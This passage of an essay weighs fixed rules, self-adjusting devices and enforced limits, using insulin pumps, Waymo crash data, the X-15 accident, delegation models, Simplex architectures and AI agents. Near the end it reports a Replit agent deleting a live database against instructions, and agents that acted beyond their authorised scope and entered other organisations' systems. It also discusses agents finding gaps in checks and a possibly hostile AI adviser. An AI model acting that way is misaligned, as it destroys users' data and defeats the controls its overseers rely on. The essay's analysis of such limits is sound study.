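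This is partly because people are inconsistent. A clinician may judge the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday, while a formula gives the same result each time. Goldberg later fitted formulas to individual clinicians' judgements and found that the formula usually predicted better than the clinician it was modelled on.

Meehl himself described a type of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly nine times out of ten, that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Supporters of the second view have this kind of fact in mind when they say that rule-writers cannot know enough. In practice, however, people who may override a formula tend to see too many exceptions, and often do worse than if they had left it alone.

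These studies are strong evidence against unaided human judgement, but they hardly support devices that revise their own rules. Most of the mechanical methods were fixed formulas or tables, and Goldberg's could have been calculated by hand. Supporters of the cautious view can also cite these studies, since a formula that somebody can read, publish and check is close to what they want. To show that people should let a device go beyond a fixed formula, one needs to compare such a device fairly with the alternative.

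### A pump that sets and revises every dose

Insulin dosing is a good case for examining this view. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood, so patients have to supply it themselves many times a day, by injection or through a pump. Too little insulin leads to high blood sugar, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death within hours.

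The amount that a person needs is hard to write down in advance. A common rule for correcting high blood sugar is

dose = (current level − target level) ÷ *S*,

where *S* is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's blood sugar. Take two patients at 210 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), both aiming for 120. If *S* is 30 for one and 90 for the other, they need 3 units and 1 unit. A rule that gave everyone 2 units would leave the first patient at 150, which is a little high, and send the second down to 30, which is dangerous. Doctors avoid this by setting *S* separately for each patient. But *S* also changes with illness, exercise, growth and the time of day, and most patients see their doctor only every few months.

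The bionic pancreas, sold as the iLet, estimates such quantities itself. It consists of a pump, a glucose sensor under the skin and software that adjusts the insulin every five minutes. The user enters a body weight but no other information about insulin needs. At mealtimes the user says which meal it is and whether it is the usual size, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. The device gives most of the insulin it estimates the meal will require, monitors blood sugar over the following hours, and changes the dose for the next meal of that type. It adjusts the steady background supply in a similar way. The user can choose among a few target levels but cannot enter a dose.

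The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested the device in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, at 16 American centres, to the device or standard care in a two-to-one ratio. People in standard care kept their usual way of taking insulin and used a continuous glucose sensor. The main outcome was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached to it, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Doctors often advise adults to aim for less than 7%.

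| | Bionic pancreas | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 219 | 107 |
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, events per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment for starting levels, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the device (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). People using it also spent about 2.6 more hours a day with their blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time spent below 54 mg/dL was practically the same in both groups, even though the usual way to lower average blood sugar is to give more insulin, which risks more lows.

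Severe hypoglycaemia, meaning an episode in which the patient needs another person's help, was more frequent with the device, though the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39). Over 13 weeks, the rates correspond to about ten events with the device and three without it, too few to show whether the device is as safe in this respect or less safe. The most common adverse event among device users was high blood sugar after a failure of the infusion set (the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the body), which a dosing algorithm cannot fix.

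Afterwards, 90 of the 107 people in standard care used the device themselves for 13 weeks. Their HbA1c and average blood sugar were lower than during standard care, by similar amounts in adults and children, according to an abstract in *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch review of a diabetes congress. One adult who had had two severe episodes of low blood sugar under standard care had two more on the device. A failed infusion set caused one child to develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from a lack of insulin.

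The 2025 meta-analysis *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pooled the available results. The device's advantage was 0.50 standard deviations in HbA1c, or about half the usual spread between patients, and 0.58 in time spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. These results come from 13 weeks of use, but the damage that patients most want to avoid takes years to appear. The case for the device therefore still assumes that a lower HbA1c will prevent that damage, as it did in older trials of other treatments.

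This trial is the best evidence for the second view, because the device took over nearly every dosing decision, revised its own settings, and left patients better off on the measure that doctors use. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the settings, because standard care ranged from injections to pumps that already adjusted some doses. A trial that isolated the effect of the revisions would give both groups the same pump and freeze one group's settings after the first few weeks. The revisions clearly reduced work, since nobody had to calculate each patient's settings or keep them up to date. Two of the device's inventors were among the trial's authors, which is common in such research but is a reason to want independent repetition.

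People still decided much in advance. The maker wrote the procedure by which the device learns, chose which targets to offer, and decided that the user could not enter a dose. Regulators have also begun to approve ranges within which makers may later change their medical software.

### Driverless cars and the people they replace

Driverless cars provide far more data, although they are a different kind of device. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driving seat. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries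 than with human drivers and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

An outside group has since reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They first had to make the crash counts comparable, because companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. They therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars, and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in about 22% of them.

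Only Waymo had disclosed its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate for Waymo alone. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Teoh and colleagues.

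Their method probably favours the human drivers slightly, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would. It also depends on the researchers' own reading of each description, and they say that nobody could keep doing this as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer "on a limited scale" but said that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

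Neither study can show much about deaths. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so even average human drivers might have gone 50 million miles without a fatal crash. EVwire reports a later claim by Waymo that, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and 48 for human drivers. EVwire's report does not mention peer review of these figures.

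Crash rates also don't count bad driving that causes no crash. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to Waymo cars that have passed stopped school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bicycle lanes. It also proposes public transport, which is much safer than human drivers, as a better comparison. Comparing the cars with human drivers is more useful to a passenger choosing between two taxis than to a city deciding how people should travel.

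These cars mostly run software that is trained and then frozen, so a car does not change its own rule after a near miss. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because of how its cars behaved near stopped school buses, engineers prepared a new version. The crash figures therefore support letting a device follow a rule that no person wrote, but they provide no direct evidence on whether it should rewrite that rule on the road. The makers prefer to freeze the software, which suggests that they see a risk in letting it change itself.

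### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

Aircraft designers took that risk more than sixty years ago with the X-15, an American rocket plane that dropped from beneath a B-52 bomber, climbed to the edge of space and glided back to land. In the thick air at low altitude, a small movement of the tail turns a fast aircraft sharply, but in the thin air at the top of the climb, the same movement does almost nothing. A controller therefore needs a low gain, or strength of correction, in thick air and a high one in thin air.

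Engineers could have worked out the right gain for each height and speed and stored it as a schedule. The third X-15 instead carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which needed neither a schedule nor measurements of the air. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain the method. Too high a gain makes a feedback loop oscillate at a characteristic frequency. The designers used the beginning of that oscillation as a signal:

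1. A filter picked out movements near the characteristic frequency.
2. A circuit measured how large they were and compared them with a fixed reference.
3. If they were larger than the reference, small motors turned the gain down. If they were smaller, the motors turned it up.

The gain thus tended to settle just below the point at which the aircraft would have become unstable. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the system's 65 flights, during which it was very reliable and coped with substantial changes to the aircraft. Engineers once coated half of the horizontal tail with experimental heat-resistant material, making it an inch thicker than the other half, and the handling did not change. The controller was most useful as the aircraft fell back into the atmosphere, where conditions changed fastest, but in most other phases pilots rated it about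 the same as the fixed gains in the other two X-15s.

Its weakness was that other things could also affect the signal. Turbulence, electrical noise or a pilot's quick movements might contain some of the characteristic frequency, and the motors then turned the gain down even though it was not too high. Very large, slow commands overloaded the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain stayed too high. On two earlier flights, this second fault had briefly left the pilot unable to control the aircraft's roll.

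Both faults occurred on Major Michael Adams's flight of 15 November 1967. About a minute after launch, sparking in the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip sent electrical noise through the aircraft. The noise lowered the gain, which would have mattered little in thick air. But the designers had also used the gain to switch the small steering rockets that a pilot needs above the atmosphere. The rockets came on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and went off when it fell below 60%. They were off for most of the time near the top of the climb, and the cockpit had no indicator to warn Adams.

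Adams later changed to a separate, manual set of rockets. By then he had switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he apparently misread it. He turned the nose further away from the direction of flight until the aircraft was travelling sideways, and at about 240,000 feet it went into a spin. He recovered at about 120,000 feet, but the gains had risen to their maximum during the spin, and the gain for pitch (the up-and-down movement of the nose) did not come down again as the air thickened. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. Because the same surfaces controlled roll, Adams lost control of roll as well. The aircraft broke up about 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and he died.

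Investigators have assigned blame differently. *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, in Popular Science, reports that the original accident board recommended giving the control room its own heading indicator and having doctors screen X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Thompson and Welsh, writing for NASA's Flight Research Center, noted that fully electrical controls, or separate tail surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. They did not blame the adaptive idea alone, but concluded that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because its purpose was to work despite such practical complications. It had worked as its designers intended, but they had not considered this combination of events.

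Almost half a century later, NASA re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), which describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, some of the same investigators (Barshi, Statler and Orr) give more weight to management and the control room. They trace the noise to a failure to require environmental testing of experimental equipment, and think Adams could very probably have been saved if ground control had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. Controllers had received erratic data for several minutes but still assured him that he was in "real good shape". The investigators also find that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, and that disengaging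 it would probably have prevented the last oscillation. They still attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from that oscillation.

Noise would not have lowered a fixed gain, so the older design was safer in that respect. But people had written the MH-96's procedure for changing the gain, and it was no more complicated than Boeing's rule for MCAS. In both cases the device acted on a measurement that had stopped representing what its designers cared about. Adaptation made the mistake harder to notice, because the gain changed constantly in normal flight and a wrong value did not look unusual.

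### Averages and unfamiliar conditions

The X-15's record shows why good average results may give false comfort. The adaptive controller had flown 64 times without losing an aircraft. Even if the risk had been the same on every flight, that record would have been compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a loss rate of about 4.6% per flight, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>64</sup> equals 0.05. More flights would have narrowed the range only for conditions like those already flown, and the calculation does not apply to a flight with a new piece of equipment sparking in the wing.

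The same doubt applies to the more recent evidence. Waymo gathered its 50 million miles in four cities with mild winters. Cruise, a competitor, had an accident in San Francisco in 2023 of a kind that probably nobody had tested for. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software then classified the collision as an impact from the side and pulled the car over towards the kerb, which is sensible after most collisions but in this case dragged her about 20 feet.

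Devices that share software can also fail together. Human drivers make more mistakes in total, but they rarely all make the same one at once. Waymo says its cars crossed thousands of junctions successfully when a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. But some cars first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the number of requests arriving at once slowed the replies. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

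Supporters of the second view reply that people and fixed rules fail in unfamiliar conditions too. Adams misread a display under a heavy workload, and experts on the ground missed the signs of trouble. MCAS applied a rule written by people to readings from a faulty sensor, and Robodebt applied another to people whose earnings it did not fit. Clinicians who override a formula because a case looks exceptional are often wrong about that. Anyone who rejects a device because it may fail in unfamiliar conditions would have to show that the alternative fails less often or less badly in them, and evidence about such conditions is necessarily thin for every option.

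Supporters of this view can also estimate the harm that human control does in ordinary cases. At the rates IIHS found, human drivers would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles, where Waymo had 64. Keeping people at the wheel as a precaution against rare events would therefore have led to about 139 more crashes over that distance. The precaution is justified only if it prevents something worse, which seems unlikely for most rare events involving a single taxi. It is more plausible for a fault that affects a whole fleet on the same day, or a dosing error that every pump repeats overnight while its users are asleep.

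## The view that people should fix the limits and leave the rest to the device

The third view can keep most of the benefit of a device such as the self-adjusting insulin pump while limiting the worst harm a fault could do. People set the largest dose the pump may ever give, and the pump chooses each dose within that limit.

This view is more than a compromise between the two earlier ones. Economists have shown that, in a simple model, a limited choice works better than either a fixed action or a free choice. Engineers have built safety systems on the same pattern for decades.

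### A sprinkler that overwaters

Economists use the term delegation for the problem of how much freedom to allow when handing a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model in 1977. Economists have mostly applied it to managers and government agencies, but it fits a device equally well.

Suppose a garden sprinkler can sense how dry the soil is. The right amount of water on a given day is *θ*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the owner knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The sprinkler measures *θ* exactly, but its maker tuned it for the greenest lawn and ignored the water bill, so it aims to deliver *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the water delivered and *θ*, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

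The owner has three options:

- Deliver the same amount every day. The best fixed amount is 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- Let the sprinkler choose. It delivers too much by *b* every day and loses *b*<sup>2</sup>.
- Let the sprinkler choose, but fit a valve that never delivers more than a cap, *c*.

To find the best cap, note that the sprinkler reaches it whenever *θ* is above *c* − *b*. On wetter days it overshoots by *b* as before, and on drier days it delivers *c*. The average loss is therefore

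*b*<sup>2</sup>(*c* − *b*) + [*b*<sup>3</sup> + (1 − *c*)<sup>3</sup>] ÷ 3,

where the first term comes from the days below the cap and the second from the days at it. As the owner raises *c*, this loss changes at the rate *b*<sup>2</sup> − (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup>. The rate is negative while *c* is less than 1 − *b*, so raising the cap helps, and positive beyond that point. The best cap is thus 1 − *b*. Putting it back into the formula gives an average loss of *b*<sup>2</sup> − 4*b*<sup>3</sup>/3, for any *b* up to 1/2.

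| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with a fixed 1/2 | Loss with a free sprinkler | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap makes little difference. At a bias of 0.3, an uncapped sprinkler does slightly worse than one that ignores the soil, while a capped sprinkler's loss is about a third lower than that of the one that ignores the soil. At 0.5, the cap is so low that the sprinkler has no choice left, and the owner might as well fix the amount.

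Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a condition for where the cap should fall, which is at the average of the right actions in the cases where it holds the device back. With a bias of 0.3, the cap holds the device back on days when *θ* is between 0.4 and 1, and those values average 0.7. An owner who found out *θ* afterwards could check the cap this way without calculus.

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied situations in which nobody can pay the better-informed party to behave differently. According to Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, they showed that no more elaborate arrangement, such as making the sprinkler report *θ* and applying a formula to the report, does better than choosing the right set of permitted actions.

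### What the cap depends on

The owner in this model knows the size of the sprinkler's bias, which is constant and always upward. If the owner is unsure of the size, a single cap may still be best. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that this holds when large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones, and that otherwise the owner should offer a choice between different sets of limits. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the device's goals are quite different from the owner's, the best limits may not form a single range.

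The owner also knows how often each value of *θ* occurs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop this assumption and judge each arrangement by its worst case instead of its average. They prove that if the bias is at most 1/2, no fixed set of limits improves on full freedom by this test. With a bias of 0.3, for example, the loss from a free sprinkler is 0.09 every day, and the loss from a capped one is also 0.09 on the driest day, when the lawn needs 1 and gets 0.7.

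Limits drawn at random can do better. In their example, with a bias of 1/2, the owner fixes the amount at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise allows anything from 1/2 to 1. This reduces the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. For a bias of 0.3, by their formula, the best random rule reduces it from 0.09 to about 0.081. That gain is small, and few hospitals or aviation regulators would tolerate the arrangement, because nobody could know beforehand what a given device was allowed to do on a given day.

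Real devices also make several decisions at once. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions with a bias of 2/3 in each, too large for either to be worth delegating alone. The best rule in this case fixes the sum of the two decisions and lets the agent choose the split. A gardener could therefore set the daily amount of water for a sprinkler that tends to overwater and let it divide that amount between two beds, because the tendency to overwater doesn't affect how it compares their dryness. A spending cap on software likewise limits the total and leaves the allocation to the software.

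Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the device's aims nearly match its owner's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that a person would need an AI system's values to match their own almost perfectly before handing it every possible decision. For a particular set of problems, the match can be much looser, and a capable system with somewhat wrong aims may still be worth using.

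Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI adviser that may be helpful or hostile. Suppose doctors know that 25% of patients need a treatment but not which ones. They let the AI see only one fact about each patient, which is true of 1% of them, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but its claims must be consistent with the known 25%, so it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. Letting it influence more patients improves the best possible outcome but also worsens the worst. The limit here is on the number of cases the AI can affect, and its owner can set that limit without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile.

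The protection weakens when about half of the patients need treatment. The AI can then steer treatment towards either the 1% or the other 99%, despite the known average.

### Simplex and the slow controller in reserve

The sprinkler's owner could set a cap because the only danger was too much water. A moving machine seldom has just one quantity to cap. For example, whether a car can safely accelerate depends on its speed, the road surface and the distance to whatever is ahead.

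Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed a general method called Simplex, in which a simple controller that engineers have verified stands ready to take over from a complex one that they cannot verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a program for sorting a list. Engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly, but they cannot prove this for a fast one. They can use the fast one safely all the same:

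1. The fast program rearranges the list through a verified piece of software that lets it move items but not add, change or delete them.
2. A timer runs while it works.
3. If it finishes in time, the verified software reads through the list once to check the order.
4. If the fast program is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is always correct, and this remains true if engineers replace the fast program with another one, or with a person.

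A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the correct one. Simplex therefore checks the situation the command would lead to. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that designers first define the safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. They then define a smaller recovery region within them, containing states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. A decision module lets the complex controller act as long as the machine stays in that region, and hands control to the simple one at the boundary.

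The two sets differ because machines have inertia. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but certainly will. A slower car, moving at 20 metres per second with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 20<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module has to brake at about 27 metres from the wall, or earlier if the complex controller might be accelerating. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin in general terms, as a band around the edge of the region whose width depends on how much the state can change in one time step.

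The module also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it did so as soon as the car was outside the 27 metres, the two controllers might alternate many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the module wait until the simple controller has had time to stabilise the vehicle.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had understood for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the envelope that the 747 design can handle.

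Simplex appeals to supporters of the third view largely because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. That controller may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, or one that keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when somebody changes it. This removes much of the difficulty of testing adaptive systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, also check the reserve controller while it runs, so that controller need not be verified in advance either. In their case study, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16 fighters without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

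Most of the work goes into finding the recovery region. For a car and a wall this takes one line of algebra, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the exact calculation may be infeasible for complicated machines. Engineers then use a region smaller than the true one, and the reserve controller interrupts more often than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that the description of this region constrains the whole switching rule. The proof also holds only for the mathematical model of the machine, so 27 metres may not be enough if the brakes are worn or the road is icy.

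### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

A system that learns by trying actions and receiving rewards may have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. Computer scientists have adapted the idea of a limit to such systems and call the result a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues build one from a written safety requirement and a rough model of the surroundings. A computer uses these to work out which actions in each situation could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. The shield can then give the learner a list of the remaining actions to choose from, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace any forbidden one with a safe one.

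One of their examples is a water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow, with a valve that has to stay where it is for three time steps after each move. If up to a litre may drain away at each step, the shield has to forbid closing the valve when only three litres are left, because the tank could be empty by the time the valve can reopen. The learner finds out for itself how to run the tank cheaply. It may choose a more costly way than necessary, but the shield will keep the tank from running dry, provided that water drains no faster than the model assumes.

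### A limit that overrules the pilot

In all these systems, the part that engineers cannot verify may also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, took control and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

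According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The designers allowed only this manoeuvre, partly because they could verify it in advance and partly because pilots already knew it from their training.

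The designers also had to decide when the device should intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an alert pilot would have acted by the time only 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to pull up. An automatic recovery that starts after that point doesn't pre-empt a pilot who was about to act.

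The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and it does not act if a part it relies on has failed, whereas MCAS went on acting on a single broken sensor. An alert pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off, so the limit binds only a pilot who is unconscious or distracted.

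Hospitals use a stricter limit of the same kind. Sha describes pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how a patient in severe pain will behave, and too much morphine is lethal, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Such pumps commonly don't respond to the button for some minutes after each dose. The people who set the pump limit how much morphine it can give, and within that limit the patient, who knows how much it hurts, decides when to ask for a dose.

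### Agreeing in advance how a rule may change

These limits all restrict a device's actions, but people can also restrict how its rule may change. This matters for medical software because makers want to retrain it as new data come in. A maker normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

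The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It asks the maker for three things:

- a description of the specific changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that each new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together.

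The maker can then release a new version without another application if it keeps to the plan and the changes leave the device within its intended use. The guidance covers both updates that people install and those the software makes by itself, so it could in principle allow a device to keep learning while in use.

The 2019 discussion paper in which the FDA first proposed the idea gives an example that shows where the boundary lies. Software in an intensive care unit monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software detects real emergencies at least as well as before. A new version that does this can go straight to hospitals. But if the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the maker wants to say so, the FDA would have to review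 the new claim, even if the prediction is excellent, because the plan does not cover it.

The people who approve such a plan approve the tests that the new rule will have to pass, since the rule itself doesn't exist yet. A weakness in those tests will therefore affect every later version.

### Workflows and AI agents

With AI agents, the question is how much of the sequence of steps people should write. *Building Effective Agents* (December 2024), published by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents, and many developers now use this distinction. In a workflow, programmers code the sequence, and a language model carries out particular steps. In an agent, the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use.

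A shop that receives complaints by email could handle them with a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, the model sorts each message into one of four types, ordinary code looks up the order, and the model drafts a reply. The model may sort a message wrongly, but it cannot skip the lookup, and it cannot issue a refund unless the code includes that step. An agent receives the task "resolve this complaint" and decides whether to search old orders, write to the courier or refund the customer. It can handle a complaint that fits none of the four types, but it can also do things that nobody at the shop considered. Anthropic advised developers to use the simplest arrangement that does the job, and to give agents stopping conditions such as a maximum number of steps.

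Several proposals divide the range between these two into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver of the agent's steps, or observer. It treats autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can therefore run at a low level, just as the owner of an accurate sprinkler can still limit it.

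Singapore's government published a governance framework for agents in January 2026 that comes close to stating the third view. It recommends that organisations assess the risks before they deploy an agent, and limit those risks in advance by restricting how independently the agent works and which tools and data it can reach.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does, and argue that nobody should build systems at the highest level. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any constraints that people have set.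 They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, because each one removes a point at which somebody could have stopped a mistake, and that agents below the highest level can provide much of the benefit. As an example of people catching a mistake, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning systems reported some 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other sources.

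Agents that write and run their own code are now common, so the argument depends heavily on its wording about constraints. Most of these agents work inside some boundary, such as an isolated computer or a restricted account, and few people defend an agent with no limits. The practical disagreement is over whether the boundaries developers use are good enough to keep an agent off the top level.

### Stated and enforced limits

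The strength of this view depends on whether the limits are only stated or also enforced. A stated limit is an instruction that works only if the device's own rule leads it to comply, while an enforced limit works through something outside that rule. A warning in the manual not to boil an empty kettle is a stated limit, and the cut-out that breaks the circuit at 140 °C is an enforced one. For an agent that buys office supplies, an instruction to spend no more than £50 is a stated limit, which a prepaid card with £50 on it would enforce.

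In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database. Replit apologised and began to separate the databases its agents use for development from live ones. If Replit has built this barrier properly, it protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

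Enforcement can fail too. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope and, in some cases, entered other organisations' computer systems. Some of those agents were working in environments that people had believed were closed.

Sha had stated the relevant condition long before: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part that guards against them. This is fairly easy to arrange for a sorting program, which does not try to get round the check. It is much harder for an agent that can write code and try many ways of reaching its goal, since one of those ways may be through a gap in the check. The economists' model avoids the problem by assuming that the sprinkler cannot open the valve further than 0.7.

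### Limits that meet an unforeseen case

Critics of the third view say that it brings back the difficulty it was meant to avoid. A limit is a rule that people write in advance, so it has the open texture that Hart found in the ban on vehicles in the park. The morphine pump is an example. Its limits are safer than they look because a patient who has had too much becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button. But relatives sometimes press it for a sleeping patient, out of kindness. In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that this had harmed patients. The pump can give a dangerous amount without exceeding any of its limits, because its programmers assumed that only the patient would press the button.

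A limit can also stop the right action. The designers of Auto GCAS had to make exceptions for landing and refuelling, since a system that always pulls up near the ground would never let an aircraft land. They knew about these cases in advance, but designers cannot make exceptions for situations they have not foreseen.

Supporters reply that writing a limit requires much less than writing a complete rule, because people have to exclude some actions but need not decide which of the others is best. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because engineers can ignore performance.

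A limit can also be somewhat wrong without losing most of its value. If the sprinkler has a bias of 0.3 and its owner sets the cap at 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7, the average loss rises only from 0.054 to about 0.057, still far better than the 0.083 from the best fixed amount. This is reassuring where harm grows gradually with the size of the error, but less so where the danger is hitting a mountain or giving a lethal dose, because being slightly over the line is then as bad as being far over it.

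Much then depends on what the device does when it reaches the limit. Stopping is usually safe for a kettle and often for a car, although Waymo's stopped cars blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its reserve controller may have to fly it in circles. An agent that halts while moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Supporters accept that designers must work out a safe fallback for each task, and that a task without one is poorly suited to this approach.

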